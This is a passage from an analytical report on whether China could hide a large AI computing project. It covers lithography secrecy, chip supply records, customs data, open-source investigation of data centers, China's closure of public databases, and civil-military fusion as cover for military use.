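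Reuters still uncovered the secret, mainly through two people with knowledge of the project. Several others confirmed parts of their account. Its reporters also found public evidence of the work. A team led by ASML's former head of light-source technology had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. A research institute in Changchun was advertising "uncapped" salaries for lithography specialists, and Huawei's recruiters had been approaching ASML staff in the Netherlands since at least 2020. This evidence showed that China was working on EUV, which was already known, but not that it had a machine.

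The prototype was running by early 2025, and the press reported its existence less than a year later. In April 2025, ASML's chief executive said that China would need many years to develop the technology. He may still be right, because a machine that produces EUV light needs much more development before it can make chips. What foreign intelligence services knew at the time isn't public. Reuters based its account on anonymous sources, and neither Huawei nor the Chinese government responded to its questions.

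The machine had made no working chips when Reuters described it. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Tom's Hardware later reported that the project involved more than 3,000 researchers and that the prototype had still not exposed a wafer. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, publicly presented its own EUV light source. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives its power as 15 watts, while commercial machines need hundreds. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts doubt China can build a viable machine within ten years. One of them thinks such announcements may be meant to persuade Washington that its export controls are pointless. If so, China has a reason to advertise some of its progress while hiding the rest, and a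 rival can't judge the Shenzhen project from a start-up's public demonstrations.

China has had more success with an older method, immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, and has been fairly secretive about that too. In July 2026, Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified the maker of the machines as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded almost three years earlier with a billion dollars in capital. The company had no website and had published nothing about its operations. An anonymous source named it, and corporate records showed its shareholders and an address it shared with a known lithography firm. The American news site The Information reported that Aishengna planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

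### Why chips are hard to hide, and for how long

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments can control the supply of new chips because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced processor dies and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. A country can dig a tunnel or build a power station by itself, but it can't easily replace these suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten also think a plant for frontier chips would be too large and complex for anyone to build secretly today.

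A sponsor with its own chip industry can conceal where some of a well-known plant's output goes, so it doesn't need a secret plant. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any plant that inspectors can't track, but this requires the consent of the state that controls the plant. Huawei is adding two plants, and Tom's Hardware notes that it is unclear who owns them. A rival may know from satellite images where the plants are and still have little idea how many chips leave them.

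This objection is weaker for the chips China has now than for those it will make later. Much of its current stock contains foreign parts. When analysts took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around export controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo. It had also stockpiled some 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before American restrictions took effect. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, so for a year or two Huawei's output will depend heavily on memory that Chinese plants are only beginning to make.

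Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support about a million H100e a year by 2028. A sponsor could then build a 100,000-H100e cluster by hiding a tenth of one year's output. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100e, and hiding 1 per cent would be enough. These forecasts are rough, and the 2030 scenario assumes that Chinese memory production expands very fast. Still, the share a sponsor would have to hide falls much faster than outsiders are likely to improve their estimates.

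### What foreign suppliers can still reveal

Memory makers currently have some of the most useful records, because they know which distributors bought their products. Financial reports can also help. Epoch AI estimated HBM smuggling from the monthly revenues of two Samsung distributors that allegedly sell restricted memory to China. It treated any revenue above their normal level as smuggling and converted it into memory at $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative, since a distributor's sales can rise for many reasons. The manufacturer could make a much better estimate by comparing its own deliveries with the sales the distributors report.

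Makers of chipmaking tools can help a rival estimate how much a plant can produce. The Dutch company Besi, which makes machines for bonding dies together, reports its Chinese revenue every quarter. China's share of its sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter, which suggests that Chinese firms were preparing to stack more dies. The figures don't show which plants bought the machines or whether they were for AI chips, but Besi's sales staff presumably know. EV Group, which makes a related machine that Huawei's plans depend on even more, is privately owned and publishes no such figures, so an intelligence service would have to ask the company or its government.

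Some foreign parts turn up where their makers say they never sold them. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that China's leading DUV machine uses lenses from the German company Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses must have arrived indirectly. Reuters found that the Shenzhen project was salvaging parts from old ASML machines, and that a Chinese auction site had listed such machines as recently as October 2025. If a rival obtained the serial number of one of these parts, the manufacturer could identify the original buyer and perhaps the dealer who resold it. However, second-hand purchases don't appear in the manufacturer's sales records, and they may have happened years before anyone checks.

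Lithography machines need regular maintenance, and the engineers who service them can see which machines a plant has and how heavily it uses them, which sales records don't show. A rival can estimate the plant's maximum output from the number of machines. If an immersion DUV machine averages 200 exposures an hour and each advanced wafer needs 35, one machine could process about 4,000 wafers a month, four times what the 100,000-H100e cluster would require. Missing a single machine from the count could therefore matter, although a plant also needs many other tools for etching, coating and inspection, some of which come from American and Japanese firms.

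No foreign manufacturer will have records of Aishengna's machines. Five of them would be enough for 20,000 wafers a month if they worked as well as this example assumes, but Potkin's source says they need further testing and are far from matching ASML's. Bank analysts quoted in the same report say that having a handful of machines does not amount to reliable mass production. Chinese chipmakers still buy many of ASML's less advanced models, and China accounted for about 16 per cent of the company's net sales in the first half of 2026.

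American policy may reduce what these suppliers can see. In July 2026 Singh, also writing for Reuters, reported that the US government was considering tighter limits on exports of foreign lithography tools to China and on servicing the tools already there. Without maintenance, Chinese plants would probably make fewer chips for some years. But the foreign engineers would no longer visit, and the plants would have a stronger reason to buy from Aishengna, whose engineers must obey China's secrecy laws.

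## Control of the press, customs data and company records

Reuters identified the owners of Aishengna, the lithography firm, from China's company records. Most large projects leave similar records. A land office approves the site, a local government files the investment plan, and customs officers log imported equipment. Open-source investigators collect these public records, along with news reports and social media posts, to learn about unannounced activity. The state keeps most of these records and can close them to the public, and in some countries it also decides what newspapers may print.

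### From a document to a photograph

Epoch AI's analysts usually search building permits and other local legal documents for information about a data center before they turn to satellite images, according to 404 Media. For Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, they combined satellite images with land-use maps and permits for gas turbines. For Colossus 2, they also used Elon Musk's social media posts to conclude that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running.

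A permit gives an address and often the size of the power supply. A tender, in which a public body invites suppliers to bid, lists the equipment the buyer wants. Company registers list owners, and local newspapers cover ground-breaking ceremonies because officials want credit for the investment. Job adverts can reveal which hardware a company uses. Epoch AI analysed more than 1,600 postings from six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and found that the companies still relied on Nvidia chips but were exploring domestic ones.

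Analysts start with documents because buying images of the whole of China would cost at least $144 million. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, built its imagery study on site information that Epoch AI's team had collected. Images of a 50-square-kilometre industrial zone named in a permit cost $750, but if the state withholds the permit, the analyst has to choose among some 190,000 areas of that size.

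Control of the press also deprives rival states of leads. In Europe and the United States, residents often oppose data centers, and their complaints, lawsuits and photographs provide evidence about the sites. China tightly controls dissent, especially about central government policy, according to AFP's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI*, which describes a July 2026 visit to Huawei's site in Guizhou province. Chinese journalists also need a state-issued press card, and the Communist Party's publicity department can tell their editors to drop a story.

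The US government has much less control over the press. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But American developers often buy land through shell companies and ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements, so a federal project could do the same without attracting much notice.

### What China has withheld

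Foreign users lost access to many Chinese records in 2022 and 2023. The table relies mainly on Kitco's *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023), Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023) and Bloomberg's *China restricts overseas access to corporate registry databases* (2023). The entry on patents and procurement comes from investingLive's summary of a report in *The Wall Street Journal*.

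| Source of records | What foreign users lost | When |
|---|---|---|
| Wind, a financial data provider | Its database of company registrations | By May 2023 |
| Qichacha and Tianyancha, company databases | Access from outside mainland China | Some months before May 2023 |
| CNKI, the main academic database | Dissertations, conference papers, statistical yearbooks, the census | 1 April 2023 |
| Patent and procurement databases | Some or all access | By May 2023 |

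China also stopped publishing some statistics. Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023) lists youth unemployment among the missing figures. The statistics bureau suspended that series in August 2023, after the rate reached a record 21.3 per cent, and resumed it in January 2024 with a new definition that excluded students.

Officials justified the restrictions on data-protection grounds unrelated to hiding AI. Wind acted after a request from China's internet regulator, under rules on sending data abroad that took effect in September 2022, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* says the regulator described the CNKI suspension as temporary and cited personal data and sensitive information about scientific achievements. But *China clamps down on access to public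 data* (McFall, 2023) relays the *Journal*'s finding that the campaign was partly a response to American think tanks' use of public records to study civil-military fusion. If so, the Chinese authorities considered open-source research on military projects effective enough to obstruct.

The restrictions inconvenienced researchers but hardly stopped their work. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) compares the restrictions to the United States closing its main academic, company and market databases to foreigners all at once, yet researchers told the outlet they could still do their work. A foreign intelligence service is even less affected, since it needs only one person inside China with a subscription. Later investigations also obtained large numbers of Chinese approvals and contracts, some signed as recently as January 2026.

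Outsiders who don't do this research see much less. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds and leaves planned Chinese projects out of its forecast for lack of information. Yet Strider (2025), a private intelligence firm, had already used open sources to identify 856 organisations involved in China's AI data centers. The projects it counted had a total planned capacity of more than 750 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second), seven times the official target for 2025. Many of them may never be built, but the comparison suggests that part of China's apparent secrecy is due to few foreigners reading the available documents.

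### Supercomputers missing from the ranking

The TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, and owners choose whether to enter. According to Tom's Hardware, China stopped submitting its fastest machines around 2021, after the United States put several Chinese supercomputing organisations on an export blacklist. The Express Tribune (2026) dates the withdrawal to 2023.

Two of the missing machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, became known because their users submitted papers for the Gordon Bell Prize, supercomputing's best-known scientific award. They had to describe what they had calculated and on which computer. The papers established that the machines existed and could run demanding programs, but gave no score that could be compared with those in the ranking. A third machine never competed for the prize, and Tom's Hardware's *China May Have Unmatched Supercomputer Abilities,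 Third Exascale Machine Apparently Online* had to rely on a newspaper report as evidence that it existed. Notebookcheck's *China's updated supercomputer list shows minimal gains* found no new systems on China's own list of its top 100 computers.

The withdrawal therefore hid the machines' exact performance better than it hid their existence. However, China let its scientists publish, which a government that wanted full secrecy would not have done. The example mostly shows that researchers want recognition, which a sponsor has to deny them to keep the work secret.

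China returned to the TOP500 ranking in June 2026. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that had never been listed, took first place with 2.198 exaflops (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). The industry analyst Addison Snell told the Express Tribune that the machine's speed didn't surprise him, but that China's decision to submit it and seek recognition did. LineShine kept first place in November, when the top ten did not change (TOP500, 2026). Fortune (2026) calls the top five the only "publicly verified" exascale computers, so the older Chinese machines still lack that status.

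A computer's absence from the list is poor evidence of a secret AI project. LineShine uses only conventional processors, and Tom's Hardware does not consider it a leading machine for AI training. The big American cloud companies don't enter their AI clusters either, and Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told the Express Tribune that LineShine wouldn't make the top five if they did.

### Customs records and mirror statistics

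A government can also falsify or withhold its trade figures. China does not appear to have stopped publishing customs figures for processors or servers, but its reporting of oil imports suggests that it could also misreport trade in these goods. For at least three years after mid-2022, Chinese customs reported no crude oil from Iran, although companies that track tankers estimated deliveries at around a million barrels a day. Much of the oil arrived labelled as Malaysian, and China recorded buying more Malaysian crude than Malaysia produces.

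When an importer's figures are missing or doubtful, analysts can use mirror statistics, which are the exporting countries' records of the same trade. If China stopped reporting server imports from Taiwan, Taiwan's reported exports to China would give nearly the same number. The two figures rarely match exactly, even when both governments are honest, because importers usually include freight and insurance in the value and a cargo may leave in one year and arrive in the next. Epoch AI's database of chip imports, listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records from around the world and figures for domestic production.

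Customs product categories are too broad to identify AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses the code for processors and controllers as a proxy, but that code also covers the chips in phones and cars. World imports under it were $304 billion in 2023. At about $31,000 each, 100,000 H100 chips would cost $3.1 billion, or 1 per cent of that total. They would be easier to notice under the code OEC uses for servers, where world imports were $35 billion, if the shipper declared them correctly.

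Shipments through third countries are a bigger problem. Suppose Taiwan exports $1 billion of AI servers to Malaysia, and a dealer there sends a fifth of them on to China. Taiwan's records will show no sale to China. Malaysia's will show a $200 million sale if the dealer declares the servers honestly, but not if the dealer labels them as used computer parts. To find the missing servers, someone has to count the ones that stayed in Malaysia. A count roughly like this revealed the gap at Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. C4ADS (2026), a study by a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025, but customs figures can't show where the chips are now.

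Hong Kong complicates the figures further, because OEC's totals for the city include large quantities of goods that traders send on elsewhere.

Records of individual shipments can sometimes follow chips through a third country. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth a total of $13.4 million, enough to buy only about 430 H100s, while Epoch AI's lowest estimate of smuggling is the equivalent of 290,000 H100s. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The records are much better for identifying routes and companies than for measuring totals, but a company's name may be very useful to a prosecutor or a spy.

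### Horinger, Xinjiang and the university contracts

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) is the most detailed public study of a Chinese AI site. Huawei publicly announced the campus, which is in Inner Mongolia, as Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* points out. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) records that workers began clearing the land in October 2023 after an official ceremony.

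Cottier and Bye then used the images to estimate the campus's size. It has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so the pair ruled them out as halls for powerful AI chips. They used the cooling units on four other buildings to estimate a capacity of 286 megawatts for computing equipment. Some fans had coloured "ghosts" in the images, showing that the fans were turning and the buildings were in use. Xataka reports two checks on the estimate, a 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators.

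Estimating computing power from that capacity required other information. Epoch AI excluded one building that was not yet running and applied a reported occupancy rate of about 76 per cent for the area's server racks, which left 170 megawatts in use. It then assumed the racks held chips that Huawei had probably sold by then. The result was 81,000 H100e, about 7 per cent of Colossus 2, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. At the efficiency of large American sites, the same 170 megawatts would have implied 134,000 to 200,000 H100e. Knowing whose chips were inside therefore affected the estimate more than better images would have.

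Epoch AI also searched China's major data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or exceed Horinger. This helps compare China's commercial capacity with America's, but a secret project could be outside those hubs.

In 2025 Bloomberg's data team found investment approvals, tenders and company filings for 39 data centers, mostly in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai, which were to use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. The reporter James Mayger then followed the lead to Yiwu, a remote desert county in Xinjiang, according to the podcast transcript in Climateer Investing's *China's Got Big Plans for AI* (2025). Bloomberg confirmed construction there, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*.

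Chinese data center developers openly named the banned Nvidia chips in their permit documents, as Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* notes. The documents omitted only how the companies would get the chips, The Decoder reports. Local officials were also advertising a 20 per cent discount on electricity. Yet people familiar with US government investigations told Bloomberg that they hadn't known about these projects. There was no proof that the chips had arrived, and two former senior American officials thought China had only about 25,000 of them. Bloomberg had found real buildings, but the chip numbers were plans, and developers seeking subsidies have reason to inflate them.

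In the third case, buyers may have tried harder to hide their purchases. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* examined published contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. Many buyers included the chips in large orders with unrelated equipment and used regional resellers that had no licence to sell Nvidia products. C4ADS treats this as concealment, but universities also use mixed orders for convenience. The total is small partly because private firms don't have to publish such contracts.

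An earlier and much broader C4ADS study, *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026), reviewed about 420,000 projects approved in Xinjiang and picked out those that mentioned data centers. Some belonged to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation under Western sanctions. One contract for surveillance equipment at a school specified the exact graphics cards and 15 facial-recognition devices. The method depends on officials using the term "data center", so it would miss a project registered as something else.

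### What commercial openness says about secret projects

Chinese state media publish details of commercial data centers that a rival might otherwise have to steal. Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* reports that computing facilities in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an average load of about 490 megawatts. It also includes aerial photographs and says that nearly 30,000 workers are building 22 projects in one development zone. Global Times' *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes* reports that the city has 720,000 server racks, 460,000 of them in operation. Foreign journalists can also visit. CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* describes about 30 food stalls serving construction workers, and CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* (2026) includes interviews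 with local farmers.

The evidence above concerns projects that need customers, investors and staff. A secret military project needs no customers, and the government can exempt it from public tendering, so the success of investigators at Horinger is weak evidence that they could uncover one. Chinese security bodies do, however, leave more paperwork than one might expect. ChinaFile, an online magazine, analysed about 76,000 procurement notices for surveillance technology, and Radio Free Asia's *China buys up US technology to keep tabs on its citizens* describes a study of thousands of purchasing records, many of them from police bodies. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* reports that Chang Guang, a satellite company under American sanctions for supplying images to Russian mercenaries and to Iran, disclosed in a research paper that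 it had trained an AI model on 16 Nvidia chips. But none of these organisations was hiding a frontier AI project, and 16 chips make a small cluster.

The two lithography projects are a better test because their sponsors did try to keep them secret. In both cases, human sources were needed to reveal the machines, and public records helped mostly by confirming what those sources had said.

Openness about commercial sites can still help a rival search for a secret one by elimination. In the earlier example, a rival checked 1,000 sites, one of them secret, and its clue flagged about 40 ordinary ones. If public records convincingly explained 900 of the ordinary sites, the same clue would flag only about four of the rest. The chance that a flagged site was the secret one would then rise from 2 to 17 per cent. This works only if the records are accurate and the secret project isn't inside one of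 the 900 sites the rival has ruled out.

### Whether silence gives a project away

A government that removes records may draw attention to what it removed, as happened when American physicists stopped publishing on fission during the Second World War. How much a rival can learn depends on how many records are removed. Suppose a rival knows that a secret project is in one of mainland China's 31 provinces and regions, but has no idea which. All of them publish data on electricity use. In a given year, an ordinary province has a 3 per cent chance of stopping publication, and the project's province has a 50 per cent chance. If one province stops, the chance that it hosts the project rises from 3 to 36 per cent. If Beijing orders all 31 to stop, the chance for each remains 3 per cent.

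The closures of 2023 were much more like the second case. They covered dissertations, the census and company shareholdings, and no one could have inferred an AI project from that mixture. Data-protection law and China's irritation with foreign think tanks were also plausible causes. The TOP500 withdrawal was narrower, and the missing supercomputers did exist, but outsiders learned about them from the prize papers. Without those papers, fear of further sanctions would have explained the silence equally well.

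A government that closes its records widely to protect one project may lose some foreign investment and make its rivals suspect projects that don't exist. In South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily*, one scholar says foreign observers "tend to assume the worst about China" when they lose access to detailed information. WMBD quotes a similar warning that the less data the world has, the less comfortable it will be dealing with China's economy.

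A narrow order to the press is less disruptive, but it can leak. China Digital Times, a website based in the United States, regularly publishes censorship instructions that Chinese journalists have passed on. If an order to stop mentioning one industrial park leaked, a rival would know exactly which site to buy satellite images of. A government can avoid this by never letting the press report on the site. If it also closed its databases years earlier for other reasons, a rival can infer almost nothing from the closure date about when the project began.

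## Civil-military fusion as cover

A government doesn't need to censor reports about a data center that has an innocent explanation. Suppose a cloud company builds one and says it is for commercial customers. A rival could read everything published about the site, including news photographs and customs records of its servers, and still not learn that the army uses half the machines. Intelligence officers call such an explanation a cover. China has many potential covers because its leaders have tried for decades to make civilian firms, universities and infrastructure serve military ends. This policy is civil-military fusion, which American writers usually call military-civil fusion.

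### What fusion means

The policy grew out of an older one that worked mostly in the other direction. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged defence factories to make civilian goods, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Hu Jintao introduced the term "fusion" in 2007, and Xi Jinping later made it a central part of his defence policy. Weinstein (2021), testifying to a US congressional commission, called it "a holistic approach to national development".

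The latest official text is the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the Chinese government published in March 2026. In WKO's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, Chapter 56 covers most of the policy without using the word "fusion". The government promises to help the armed forces adopt civilian science and to make military and civilian standards compatible. It also wants all major infrastructure to meet defence requirements, and the military and civilian sectors to share important facilities and general-purpose equipment.

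Civil-military fusion is broader than ordinary defence contracting. An army that buys translation software from a company is simply a customer, whereas fusion also affects how civilians build a port or a computer network before the army has ordered anything. Fusion also differs from state ownership. A state-owned company may do nothing for the army, while Sichuan Tengden, which reports no state ownership, has sold a combat drone to China's Rocket Force. The term "dual-use" describes a technology, such as an AI chip, that has both civilian and military uses regardless of government policy.

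### A commission that stopped advertising itself

In 2017 the Communist Party set up a Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission under Xi, and the provinces then created their own. But the term "military-civil fusion" soon disappeared from major government plans. According to The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024), it appeared at least 10 times in the 2016 Five-Year Plan and not at all in the next one. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the US National Security Council, told the magazine that Washington had "made it radioactive" by talking about it so much.

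*The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026), an article in The Diplomat, argues that Beijing hid the policy instead of ending it. The party's charter still listed fusion among its strategies after its 2022 revision, and public sources mentioned the central commission's office as late as that year. Shandong's provincial commission was still operating in 2025. Guangdong's published plan for 2021 to 2025 barely mentions fusion, but an appendix lists a separate provincial fusion plan that the province never released.

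The central commission probably still exists. *China Pursues 'National Strategic Integration' for its Centenary Goals*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, describes it as responsible for "national strategic integration", a broader successor to fusion. According to IGCC (2025), a University of California report, Xi's government also tightened its control of research in 2023 by creating a Central Science and Technology Commission.

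The Diplomat article overstates the change, though, when it says Beijing removed fusion wholesale from public documents. Tang (2026), in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, reads Chapter 56 as the plan's section on fusion and finds that it largely repeats earlier plans. Beijing dropped the label but kept publishing much of the content. The main loss for rivals is that they can no longer find the institutions involved by searching for the label. In 2016 a marine laboratory in Qingdao and the navy's submarine academy founded the Joint Laboratory for Maritime Military-Civil Fusion, which has fitted underwater gliders with acoustic sensors for hunting submarines. It is now called the Joint Laboratory for Applied Marine Science and Technology. A newcomer would take it for an ordinary oceanography project, although anyone who knew the old name could trace the laboratory to its new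 one.

### The duty to assist

Claims that Chinese firms must help the state usually rest on the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to protect any secrets they learn about it. Article 17 lets intelligence officers requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, in return for payment. The security services could therefore claim space in a data center and forbid its owner to mention it. However, the law concerns intelligence work, and doesn't explicitly require a company to train a model for the army or give the army its technology.

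The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 is broader but harder to use secretly. Once the state has ordered mobilisation, it can requisition civilian property that the armed forces need, with compensation. Such an order would alarm rivals, so it is no use for a hidden project in peacetime. The preparations the law requires are more useful. Local statistical offices must give mobilisation officials data on the resources in their area, so officials may already know which commercial data centers could serve the army and who runs them.

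### Universities and private suppliers

China's industry ministry oversees seven universities with close ties to the defence industry, known as the Seven Sons of National Defense. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024, and found that the seven had won 114 of them. A foreign company or university would probably be careful with these seven, but other universities also win military work. East China Normal University, which an Australian think tank rated a low risk, won five contracts, including one for software that models the surroundings of unmanned vehicles. Eight universities with at least two contracts weren't in the think tank's database.

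Military work brings some secrecy onto campus. *Role of Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) quotes the analyst Zi Yang, who says universities that want to take part must "submit to repeated secrecy inspections". A university can pass these inspections and still teach foreign students, publish papers and run joint laboratories abroad.

Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, 243 were private companies that reported no state ownership, and together they won 764 contracts. iFlytek Digital won the most of these, with 20. Its former parent, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, has been on an American export blacklist since 2019. iFlytek reportedly gave up its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership were iFlytek executives. Private companies also lead the PLA's purchases of tools built on DeepSeek's models, according to the Jamestown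 Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025).

### How a civilian body hides a military purpose

An army that wants a frontier model can ask a cloud company to enlarge a commercial site instead of building a data center on a base. The company buys the chips in its own name, as it does every year. A university employs the researchers, who can keep publishing harmless papers, so rivals don't see the kind of sudden stop in publication that alerted Flyorov in 1942. The army pays through a service contract with a vague title and collects the finished weights on a few disks. A rival that knows the site's address, owner and power supply may still be wrong about its purpose.

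A large commercial site can hide a good deal of secret work. Huawei's Horinger campus, which Epoch AI estimated at about 81,000 H100e, gives a sense of scale, although no public evidence suggests that it hosts a hidden military project. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy an eighth of a campus that size for a month, and the extra power and cooling would look like a normal rise in commercial demand. A run a hundred times larger would need the whole campus for about a year, leaving no capacity for commercial customers.

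Some Chinese data centers openly serve both civilian and military customers. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) describes a general-purpose computing center in Chengdu that also advertises drone development and military databases. Huawei founded it with two state-owned companies, neither of which was on an American restricted list. Strider sells this kind of screening, so it has some interest in finding risks, but the center itself promotes its military services.

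Strider also found that 88 of 856 organisations behind China's AI data centers had ties to the military, the defence industry or bodies under American restrictions. The ties could be as slight as being registered as a supplier. The 856 organisations, which include parent companies, were behind 207 data centers, or about four per site. If each organisation had a 10 per cent chance of such a tie, independently of the others, about 35 per cent of sites would have at least one. A tie is therefore weak evidence of a secret project, because even if every secret site had one, ties would be only about three times as common at secret sites as at ordinary ones.

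| Channel | What civilian cover does to it | What a rival can still use |
|---|---|---|
| End-user checks | The buyer is a civilian body on no blacklist | Visits, if the host agrees; suppliers' service records |
| Procurement tracing | The army's name is missing from orders for chips and equipment | Company accounts, payments, losing bidders |
| Satellite images | The site looks like a commercial data center because it is one | Capacity and growth |
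| Chip accounting | Analysts count the chips as commercial | The country's total supply |
| Human sources | Many staff don't know who the real customer is | Cloud engineers, researchers, displaced customers |

Civil-military fusion most weakens end-user checks, which require an American exporter to find out whether a Chinese buyer will put restricted goods to military use. The exporter usually starts by searching government lists of forbidden customers, but McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the private companies and research institutions in their data were under no American sanctions. US officials can visit a buyer in China only if the Chinese commerce ministry agrees. Since October 2022 Washington has pressed the ministry by threatening to blacklist buyers whose government keeps blocking inspections. Visiting officials can confirm that the servers are where the buyer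 said they would be, but they can't easily establish who uses them over a network.

Tracing purchases is difficult for a similar reason. The universities that C4ADS caught buying restricted chips had named the chips in public contracts, whereas a cloud company's order doesn't show who will later rent them. The company's revenue may offer a clue. If 100,000 H100e rent for $2 an hour each, a fully booked cluster brings in about $1.75 billion a year. A company with far less revenue than its chips should earn might be lending them to someone, or it might just have few customers. If the army pays the market price, its use of the chips won't cause a revenue shortfall.

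Working through a private company also lets the government deny responsibility. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces* describes MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou that uses AI to track American bases and warships. It holds the certificate that PLA suppliers need but isn't part of the armed forces, and it doesn't name its customers. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told the newspaper that the state can disclaim the actions of such companies even when it directs them. But MizarVision advertises its work, so it is better evidence of deniability than of secrecy.

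### Where inspectors would draw the line

If the United States and China agreed to limit only military AI, inspectors would have to decide which sites were military. Ownership is a poor guide because private companies win many PLA contracts. How a site is used is a better guide, but a cluster may work for a hospital in the morning and a missile institute at night. China Telecom published research with the PLA's National University of Defense Technology in 2025 and has also worked on AI with American, British and Australian organisations. Classing the whole company as military would open much of China's civilian network to foreign inspectors, while classing it as civilian would leave a large network where the PLA could work unseen.

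The host could refuse inspection of either kind of site, citing state secrets at a military one and commercial secrets at a civilian one. Inspectors would have trouble proving bad faith, because a cloud company that refuses to show foreigners its customers' work may just be honoring its contracts.

An agreement could cover every computing cluster above a certain size, whoever owned it. Inspectors would then have to account for the computing at each site but wouldn't need to decide whether it was military, which would make civilian cover much less useful. The agreement would also expose far more companies to inspection, including American ones, and they would probably lobby against it.

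### How much of the economy the state can use

Officials in the first Trump administration made the strongest claims about fusion. Vice President Mike Pence said in October 2019 that every company in China, even a foreign one, had to share its technology with the Chinese military "by law and presidential fiat". Three months later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also called this a legal duty. If they were right, any company in China could serve as cover.

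CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, disputed this picture. It described fusion as largely an aspiration, which Beijing pursued more through incentives than coercion. Few private companies had taken part in defence projects, because commercial work often paid better and the licensing and secrecy requirements were burdensome. State-owned arms makers also protected their monopolies. More than 35 investment funds for fusion together expected to raise over $68.5 billion, but some appeared to overstate how much money they had and to leave part of it unspent.

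Kania and Laskai wrote that the party-state needs no law to make a company hand over technology. A related CNAS commentary (2021) says that Chinese companies have several times acquired sensitive technology and covertly passed it to the military. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) told a congressional commission that military-civil fusion was an important part of Beijing's strategy and might matter especially in fields such as AI.

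Later evidence suggests that more outsiders now take part, though many obstacles remain. The South China Morning Post's *Why red tape is a bigger challenge than US* (2025) reports that private companies are becoming a real force in defence procurement, despite bureaucracy, sanctions and corruption. Tang notes that the 2026 plan calls for better "green channels", or fast-track routes, for bringing civilian technology into the armed forces. He takes this as a sign that the ordinary routes still work badly, nine years after Xi set up the commission. War on the Rocks also describes persistent corruption in major military projects.

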